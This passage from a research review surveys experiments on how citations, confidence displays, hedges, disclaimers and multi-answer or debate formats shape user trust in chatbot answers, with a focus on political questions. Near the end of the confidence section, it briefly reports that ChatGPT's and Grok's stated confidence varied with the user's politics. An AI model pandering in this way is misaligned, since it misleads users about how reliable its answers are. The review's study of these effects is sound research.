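The effort of checking sources is another obstacle. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*. The users said sources were important but complained that verifying them took work and that some were unreliable. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with information about sources, signs of confidence or neither. Sources and confidence signs had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct.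 Users seldom get such feedback on political answers, so misplaced trust may last longer.

### Showing the evidence next to the answer

A system can spare users most of this work by showing the relevant part of the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with 162 people and three articles about threatened animals. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted details such as the location of a study and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers they saw were wrong.

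One group had the full article. Another had the three passages that a keyword-based search method selected as the best matches for the answer. The third had an AI-written explanation. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although its explanations sometimes included objections to the wrong ones. However, they told participants that a different AI would check the answer.

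| Result | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups behaved differently. People who read the AI explanation accepted almost all the answers, including about 60% of the wrong ones. People who read the passages worked faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest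 that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages did not contain enough information.

The full article had a clearer advantage for answers that listed or summarised several points. People who had the article were significantly more accurate on these answers than those who read the AI explanation. They also seemed more accurate than those who read the passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

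Quotations should help most with simple political facts. If a chatbot gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for fixing a ballot signature but quoted the current rule, they could see the mistake in seconds.

Quotations are less useful for detecting an answer that misleads by presenting accurate facts selectively, because the quoted passages will support it. In the experiment, a separate search method chose the passages. If the same model writes the answer and selects the quotations, any slant in the answer is likely to affect the quotations too.

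The experiment also shows only how well the passages work for people who look at them. Participants had to click to see the supporting information, and Irons and colleagues excluded those who rarely did.

Even when more detailed evidence makes people warier of AI answers, they may not act on that wariness. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written text about Mars missions. With the standard display, they could click on part of a chatbot's answer to see the exact source text. The new display broke answers and papers into separate claims, matched them, and marked claims in the answer that lacked support and claims in the papers that the answer had left out.

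Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 with the new display, but participants kept about as much of the AI's text as before. They also found the new display harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it took effort away from editing. Their measure of reliance counts how many words people changed, so correcting one crucial number would barely change it. They cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. The new display may therefore have failed to reduce reliance because of its extra complexity, especially as the standard display already quoted the source.

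Prompting users to check sources may also help them calibrate their trust. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*), six people decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to trivia questions. They opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

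The checking route predicts this result, but six people are too few to establish it. The reported totals also imply that when participants did not open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source and only about 62% of those with a matching one. That is odd, because without opening the source they could not tell whether it matched.

### The political leaning of the source

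A Republican might give more weight to an answer that cites Fox News than to the same answer citing The New York Times. If citations affect trust through the outlet's authority, its name should matter even to people who never open the page. If they affect trust by letting people check the claim, the name should matter less once people have read a supporting passage.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, it made little difference whether a fact-checking chatbot leaned left or right. The two chatbots they built used different news sites, but they also had different political instructions and gave different answers, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the sources. A direct test would keep the answer and the quoted passage the same and change only the name of the outlet.

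A report that goes against an outlet's usual position deserves more weight, as does an answer that goes against a chatbot's suspected bias. But readers can judge sources this way only if they know the outlets, and many will not, particularly when a chatbot cites obscure ones. In the Icelandic study, Einarsson and colleagues found that the web-search answers never cited the country's most widely used and most trusted news source. A label describing each outlet's owner or political position could help, but it could also lead partisans to dismiss accurate reports from the other side. An experiment on such labels would therefore need to include both right and wrong answers citing outlets on each side.

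## Experiments on stated confidence and uncertainty

Few users open a chatbot's sources, so a chatbot could help them see which answers most need checking by stating how sure it is. In experiments, statements of uncertainty reduced overreliance when they appeared mainly on wrong answers. When they did not match accuracy, they changed how many answers people accepted but did little to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of these experiments used medical questions, trivia or shopping tasks.

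### How systems show and estimate uncertainty

Suppose a voter asks about Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature. A chatbot could show its uncertainty in several ways:

- Hedged wording puts the doubt in the sentence, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it is 10 November."
- A percentage gives a figure, such as "60% confident".
- A label sorts answers into groups, such as "low confidence".
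- Coloured text marks the doubtful part, here the date.
- A general disclaimer appears on every answer and warns that the chatbot can make mistakes.

All of these except the general disclaimer require estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways to do this.

One method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to words as it writes. Models often build a word from several pieces, each with its own probability. Villavicencio and colleagues combine them like this:

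uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its pieces)

If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, its uncertainty is about 29%. The method can mark individual words, but it measures uncertainty about which word comes next, which may have little to do with the facts. For example, a model might split probability between "Sunday" and "8 November" when both are correct.

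Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the meanings of its answers. If eight of ten replies give the same date, the confidence estimate is 80%. Comparing meanings avoids treating a change of wording as doubt, but the method misses errors that the model makes every time. A model that learned an outdated deadline in training could repeat it in all ten replies.

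The simplest method is to have the model report its own confidence. This works with almost any chatbot, but models tend to be overconfident. Testing the model on questions with known answers can partly correct for this. If it is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, developers can show users 70%.

### Why a display must mark the wrong answers

The chatbot in the earlier example gets 80 of 100 true-or-false answers right. Suppose it marks 20 of the 100 as low confidence. A user accepts every unmarked answer. She either rejects the marked ones, which means believing the opposite, or checks them and always finds the truth.

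| Marked answers that are wrong (of 20) | Correct beliefs if she rejects marked answers | Correct beliefs if she checks them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 68 | 84 |

A reader who accepted every answer would hold 80 correct beliefs, so rejecting the marked answers helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Marks placed at random would fall on about four wrong answers and 16 right ones, so rejecting all 20 would leave the reader worse off.

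Checking is safer because the user loses only time if a marked answer turns out to be right. But if the marks were random, checking the 20 marked answers would reveal no more errors than checking any other 20.

With a more accurate chatbot, even a display that flags every error can leave a user with fewer correct beliefs. If 95 of 100 answers were right, and the display flagged the five wrong ones along with 15 right ones, a user who believed the opposite of all 20 flagged answers would hold 85 correct beliefs, compared with 95 if she had accepted every answer.

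### Hedged wording

An early experiment tested hedges that were unrelated to accuracy. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers, half of them wrong, based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

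| Group | Final answers matching the AI's | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with unhedged answers. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance.

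Random hedges may have helped because so many of the answers were wrong. A first-person hedge increased people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and reduced it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gain outweighs the loss.

Hedging can lower overall accuracy when most answers are right. In the audit of voting questions by de la Fuente and colleagues, 12% of the English answers to ordinary questions were outdated or wrong. If a first-person hedge again raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 on right ones, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.6 points (0.12 × 8.4 − 0.88 × 3.0). An impersonal hedge would lower it by about 8.5 points, because it made people reject many more right answers.

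This calculation covers only the effect of a hedge on the answer that contains it. Hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw no hedges. These breakdowns were exploratory and used only eight questions.

Hedges also led people to check some answers. People in the first-person group reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. However, their willingness to use the system again was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges. A developer who adds hedges that make users more accurate might therefore lose some of those users.

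Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured smaller changes of mind. They showed 304 Americans 12 factual claims and 12 contested opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Participants rated each statement on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI response and rated it again. They could not choose exactly 50%. Wu and colleagues used two measures:

belief switch = 1 if the rating crosses 50%, and 0 otherwise

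belief shift = change in the rating, counted as positive if it moves towards the AI's position

If the AI supports a claim and a user's belief in it rises from 40% to 65%, her belief shift is 25 points and she has switched sides. A rise from 60% to 85% is also a 25-point shift, but she has not switched sides. A drop from 60% to 55% is a shift of −5 points.

The responses varied in detail and tone. Brief ones gave one source and one key fact, while detailed ones gave at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics. The tone was hedged, plain or emphatic (using words such as "undoubtedly"). Wu and colleagues call the plain tone "medium confidence", but it just had no hedges or emphatic words.

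| Tone | Average belief shift | Cases in which people moved against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | about 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | about 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | about 17.5% |

Extra detail increased the belief shift by about 3.7 points and roughly doubled the odds of a switch. A plain tone also roughly doubled those odds compared with a hedged tone, while an emphatic tone had no clear effect on them. Wu and colleagues suggest that sounding overconfident makes a response less persuasive, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that hedging reduces persuasion, because their main analysis compared the plain and emphatic tones with the hedged tone, not with each other.

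People were more likely to move their answers away from the AI's position when it hedged. Even a one-point move counted, so some of these moves may reflect imprecise use of the slider, but that should affect all three tones about equally. Confusion about the AI's position does not explain the difference either, because people misread it in about 10% of cases, with similar numbers for each tone.

A hedged answer can reasonably move someone away from the view it supports. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim may expect the AI to confirm it firmly, so hesitant support could be a reason for doubt. Unsure verdicts on headlines had a similar effect in some experiments.

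In the factual task, the AI was always right, although participants did not know this. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and hedging could only slow that improvement. The results therefore show a risk of underreliance, but not whether hedging would protect people from wrong answers or whether a detailed, plainly worded falsehood would persuade people as well as a truth. The factual claims, such as one about the location of the 2016 Summer Olympics, were also unlike political disputes.

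### Coloured text and marked reasoning

Colour coding worked well when researchers set it up to mark the errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length, and participants looked up the figures with a search tool based on GPT-3, an early language model.

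One group saw the tool's answers in plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red marks. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer was often wrong, and the two groups with colour coding saw the wrong measurements in red. On that task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

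The colours worked mainly by prompting people to check. Among people who saw colours and began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. Ratings of the tool's reliability hardly differed between the groups.

Success was more likely in this experiment because the red marks coincided with the errors and asking again usually fixed them. Asking again usually worked because Spatharioti and colleagues had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first in the last task. A voter who asks a chatbot again about Arizona's deadline may get the same outdated date. Even in the experiment's favourable conditions, more than two fifths of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

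Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays that did not reliably mark errors. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty display, and the rest saw one of three:

- A bar showed the uncertainty of the whole answer.
- A diagram split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
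- Red shading marked individual words, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

| Display | Agreement overall | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Word shading was the only display that significantly changed overall agreement. It raised agreement by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so people accepted more answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A few red words may make the rest of the answer look more reliable, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

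The diagram of reasoning steps made people check answers less often. People who saw it opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. But the diagram is a weak check on the answer, because the same model produced both the answer and the scores in the diagram.

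None of the displays significantly affected how many questions people answered correctly. The most likely reason is that the scores often failed to flag wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident when wrong, so they did not select answers for the accuracy of their scores. The difficulty of the questions may also have limited how much people could gain.

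The experiment cannot show which level of detail is best, because the displays also took their uncertainty estimates from different sources. The word shading used word probabilities, while the other displays used the model's own reports.

### What users understand by "confidence"

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Almost 95% said they sometimes checked its answers, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. Those who checked mostly looked for information elsewhere online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

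On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked answers only when something seemed obviously false. Checking only in those cases would leave most plausible errors unchecked. Given the browsing records, the survey probably overstates how carefully people check.

In interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29, the same researchers found that people understood "confidence" in different ways. If a chatbot shows "85% confident" below an answer about immigration, one reader may think the answer has an 85% chance of being right, another that 85% of its statements are accurate, and another that 85% of it comes from the cited source. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

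Only the first reading fits the usual definition of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could discourage a user from checking an answer because she thinks the system has already checked it. Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but their answers suggest that a percentage needs an explanation.

In an experiment with 5,151 people, some chatbot answers came with a signal of high or low confidence, such as 85% or 30%. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence signals at 3.77 and those with low-confidence signals at 3.62. The same participants rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The confidence signals were unrelated to accuracy, but they affected people's judgement about as much as correctness did.

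Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. The type of display no longer made a significant difference. Each person saw only one answer and made no decision based on it, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether confidence signals would change what people do.

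Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence, partly because interviewees saw a confident mistake as much worse than a hesitant but correct answer. That may protect trust in the system, but it has a drawback if users reject the answers marked as doubtful. People may also learn to ignore a low-confidence label if it appears on many right answers.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to political fact-checking. Its 208 participants saw claims from professional fact-checking sites such as Snopes and Full Fact, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. They could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, while others read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, for example because the two documents conflicted. Participants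 then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Those who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the documents. A confidence score may therefore work best as a prompt to look at evidence already on the screen.

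### General disclaimers

A disclaimer on every answer can help only by making people more careful in general, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. People may also not notice the disclaimer.

In an online experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 adults saw an accurate chatbot conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. 55% of participants failed a question testing whether they remembered what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them did not change the result.

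Other disclaimers may do better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which statements about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

Warnings could be more informative if they appeared only on topics where errors are more likely. Audits have found outdated answers for states that recently changed their voting rules, so a chatbot could add, "Arizona's deadline changed this year. Confirm it with your county election office." This would also give users an easy way to check the answer.

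### Unsure chatbots and unsettled evidence

When a political fact is contested, a chatbot can be unsure of its answer, the evidence can be unsettled, or both.

| Evidence | Chatbot | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Sure | Whether every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens | "No. The number of jobs is not fixed." |
| Settled | Unsure | A voting deadline that has just changed | "I could not confirm the current date. Check with the election office." |
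| Unsettled | Sure | How much immigration costs workers who did not finish high school | "Researchers disagree about the size of the losses." |
| Unsettled | Unsure | Whether removing immigrants opens up jobs for citizens | "I found one national study, and there may be newer ones." |

A label of "60% confident" doesn't show whether the chatbot is unsure about a settled fact or the evidence itself is unsettled. If the fact is settled, the user can check elsewhere and become confident. If the evidence is unsettled, further searching may tell her more about the dispute, but she should remain uncertain.

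Confidence percentages are harder to test on unsettled questions because auditors don't know which claims are true. But auditors can test whether the chatbot accurately describes the state of the research.

The wording of a hedge somewhat affects how people interpret it. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 51.5% blamed poor or conflicting information or a hard question, and only 7.4% blamed the AI's own limitations. Among those who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations, but a larger share, 41.3%, still blamed the information or the question.

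That misunderstanding matters in politics because if a chatbot hedges on a settled claim after its search fails, the user may conclude that experts are divided. One low-confidence message in Warren and colleagues' experiment warned of possible disagreement "in the math world" over how to calculate acceleration, which is basic physics. A similar message about vaccine safety would imply a scientific controversy that does not exist.

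When the evidence is uncertain, a range seems to work better than a vague warning. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in news-style texts that did not involve AI. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the estimate (for unemployment, 1,484,000 people), another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

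| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it or in the writers. The verbal warning reduced both kinds of trust, but the second experiment did not replicate the drop in trust in the writers.

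People who trusted the number less after the warning may have been reasonable to do so. "Somewhat higher or lower" doesn't indicate how far off the estimate could be, while the range shows that the true figure is probably within about 5% of it.

Readers may not pay much attention to the size of a range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and this made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers might therefore need a comparison, such as whether last year's figure falls within the range, to tell a precise estimate from a rough one.

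In a larger experiment with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that giving a range around Covid-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Individuals can still react in opposite ways. In earlier studies described in a 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

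### Which findings should apply to political answers

In politics, as in any other subject, error markings that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones cannot help users choose between them, however clear the display.

The tendency to trust a hedged answer less should also carry over to contested political facts. The best evidence comes from van der Bles and colleagues, whose texts included contested topics such as climate change and immigration statistics. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they responded to the uncertainty. In Li and Aral's experiment, which included policy debates, orange highlighting that marked conflicting or missing evidence also lowered trust. But people may be less suspicious of official statistics than of a chatbot they think favours the other party.

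Tone may have less effect in familiar disputes such as abortion or gun control. Wu and colleagues found that people with strong initial beliefs changed their views less, and that the effects of different tones differed much more clearly among people with weak initial beliefs.

The benefits of checking are less likely to carry over to contested political facts. A car buyer can settle a doubtful measurement with one more query and has little reason to prefer a particular answer. A partisan who sees "I'm not sure, but" before an unwelcome fact may use the hedge as a reason to dismiss the fact, or search until she finds a page that supports her view. She may also overlook the same hedge on an answer she likes.

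Researchers could test whether partisans treat hedges differently on welcome and unwelcome answers. They could randomly add hedges to right and wrong answers, some favorable to the participant's party and some not, then measure how much participants change their beliefs and which answers they check. If partisans discount only unwelcome hedged answers, displaying confidence would increase political disagreement even if the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated.

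A stated percentage could also vary with the user's politics, as ChatGPT's and Grok's confidence did in *AI Pandering*. A developer could reduce this problem by estimating confidence separately, asking the model the question again without the user's earlier messages.

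## Experiments on showing disagreement and several viewpoints

Users may have reason to doubt a chatbot when its answers or sources disagree, even if they see no confidence estimate. In experiments, visible disagreement made people less likely to accept an AI answer, but it did not always make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debates between two AIs improved people's judgement more than a single adviser that was wrong half the time. Most of these experiments used trivia or science questions, and the closest to politics concerned Covid-19 and climate change.

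### Four signs of disagreement

Disagreement can reach a user in several forms, which carry different information:

- An answer can contradict itself. If a chatbot writes that immigration has no effect on anyone's employment and then that it reduces teenagers' working hours, at least one statement needs correcting.
- Repeated runs of one model, or several models, can give different answers. If the answers are incompatible, at least one is wrong, but the user cannot tell which.
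- Sources can conflict with each other or with the answer. One source may be outdated, or researchers may really disagree.
- A system can argue two sides in full. Its designer arranged this disagreement in advance, so the disagreement itself is no evidence about the claim. Only the arguments can be.

### How much a second answer is worth

Suppose a user thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true and asks two chatbots, each right 80% of the time on both true and false claims. If their errors are independent, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. When both answer "true", the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and her belief should rise to about 91%. When one answers "true" and the other "false", the ratio is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and her belief should stay at 40%.

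The answers cancel out only because the chatbots are equally accurate. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time answers "true" and one that is right 60% of the time answers "false", the combined likelihood ratio is 9 × 2/3 = 6, and her belief should rise to 80%.

Chatbots often share errors, because they learn from similar text and may retrieve the same pages. In the audit of voting questions, five of six systems gave the same outdated Arizona deadline. To see the effect, suppose the second chatbot repeats the first one's answer a share *s* of the time and otherwise answers independently. When both answer "true":

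likelihood ratio = 4 × (s + 0.8 × (1 − s)) ÷ (s + 0.2 × (1 − s))

| How often the second chatbot repeats the first | Likelihood ratio | Belief after two "true" answers | Share of the first chatbot's errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 91% | 80% |
| Half the time | 6 | 80% | 40% |
| Always | 4 | 73% | 0% |

When chatbots share errors, their agreement is less informative and they disagree less often. If their errors are independent, the two chatbots disagree on 32 of 100 claims, and the first is wrong on 16 of those. A user who checked all 32 and always found the truth would end with 96 correct beliefs, compared with 80 if she had accepted all of the first chatbot's answers. If the second chatbot repeated the first's answer half the time, they would disagree on only 16 claims, and checking those would give her 88 correct beliefs.

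Repeated runs of one model probably share more errors than models from different companies do. Systems from different companies sometimes conflict sharply. Grok and Perplexity, for example, gave opposite verdicts on about one post in seven.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight difficult trivia questions, each with two possible answers. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

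| What came with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with more of the wrong ones than the right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people were correct 52.6% of the time when answers had sources but no explanation, and 44.5% of the time when they had neither.

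Sources could show participants that Theta's answer conflicted with the evidence, and 45 wrote that they had rejected the answer for this reason. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, even those who opened one usually answered incorrectly. They were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but left them closed.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

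The contradictions arose by accident, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether people would also reject right answers that contradicted themselves.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) put contradictions into both right and wrong answers. Their 604 participants agreed with 85.2% of consistent answers and 62.3% of contradictory ones. Agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. In their main analysis, the researchers did not test whether contradictions affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently, but a reader who doesn't know the subject has little basis for treating them differently.

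A contradiction therefore helps users only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. This was true of the answers Kim and colleagues used, but they had asked ChatGPT to explain why each wrong answer was correct. A model may contradict itself more often when asked to defend an error than when it makes an ordinary mistake. For example, an answer can give an outdated voting deadline without contradicting itself.

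People can learn to take contradictions more seriously. Before the questions, some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. These participants agreed with only 57.1% of contradictory answers but still agreed with 87.3% of consistent ones. Videos presenting the models as tools or companions did not have this effect.

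In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on AI errors and found that none had varied the subject matter to see whether people examine some topics more closely. It is therefore unclear whether people would notice contradictions more readily in political answers. A partisan might look for them only in answers she dislikes.

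### Several answers to the same question

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested what happens when people see several AI answers at once. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving their own answer, participants read one, two or three passages based on replies from GPT-3.5. Some passages named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others named Germany.

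The table covers people whose first answer differed from the AI's answer, or from the majority answer when three passages disagreed.

| Passages | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less likely to follow the majority, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance fell from 95% to 71%, while relative self-reliance rose from 5% to 31%. If the AI is usually right, the harm from following fewer right answers would outweigh the benefit of following fewer wrong ones.

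People's caution may still have been reasonable. If three passages are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a two-to-one majority is only as strong as a single answer, because the dissenting passage cancels out one of the two that agree. But a split also suggests that the system is less accurate than the user had assumed. Some participants still treated the majority as strong evidence, and one was confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three passages named it.

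Lee and colleagues also report that disagreement improved comprehension of the passages. They found this only after adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages and which came first, and it held for two passages but not for three. Participants said the differences made them stop and read more carefully. In simulations of more accurate models, showing three passages still lowered ratings of the AI's ability, so a reliable system could lose trust it deserved.

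*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several responses had no significant effect on how people perceived the system. Some participants checked the responses against each other, but they did not always take disagreement as a bad sign. Some seemed to see it as evidence of broad knowledge, and the researchers suggest that people may value varied answers on subjective matters.

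In politics, users who treat differing AI answers as different viewpoints could mistake an error for a difference of opinion. If an AI gives 8 November as Arizona's deadline in one run and 10 November in another, the user needs the official date. But two answers about whether border security matters more than economic growth may both be worth reading.

### Debates compared with a single adviser

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), one model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance compared with a single explanation, but people did not do significantly better than with a search engine. The experiment was small, with 16 people per condition, according to Kim and colleagues.

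Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested fuller arguments about Covid-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral particles than surgical masks, which someone who strongly supports masks could wrongly reject.

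In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question either. In the comparison sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct in about half the sessions. The AI could cite reference material in both formats. Participants judged each claim before and after the session, which took about 11 minutes.

| Participants | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
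|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over the single adviser was clear among people with mainstream views but not statistically significant among sceptics.

The single adviser did poorly mainly because it so often argued for the wrong side. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from about 61% to 37% when it was wrong. For an adviser that is right a share *p* of the time, expected accuracy is therefore about:

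84% × p + 37% × (1 − p)

People with an adviser that is right about 70% of the time should judge about 70% of claims correctly, the same as the debate group. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, they should judge about 79% correctly. These estimates assume that people respond to an ordinary chatbot's mistakes as they did to an adviser told to defend a falsehood. If they do, replacing a usually accurate answer with a debate could leave users worse informed.

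Debate looks more useful when the system is often wrong. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. When an adviser wrongly contradicted a right answer, sceptics kept their answer 60.9% of the time, compared with 39.5% for people with mainstream views. The two groups accepted right corrections at similar rates, so the sceptics were not dismissing all advice.

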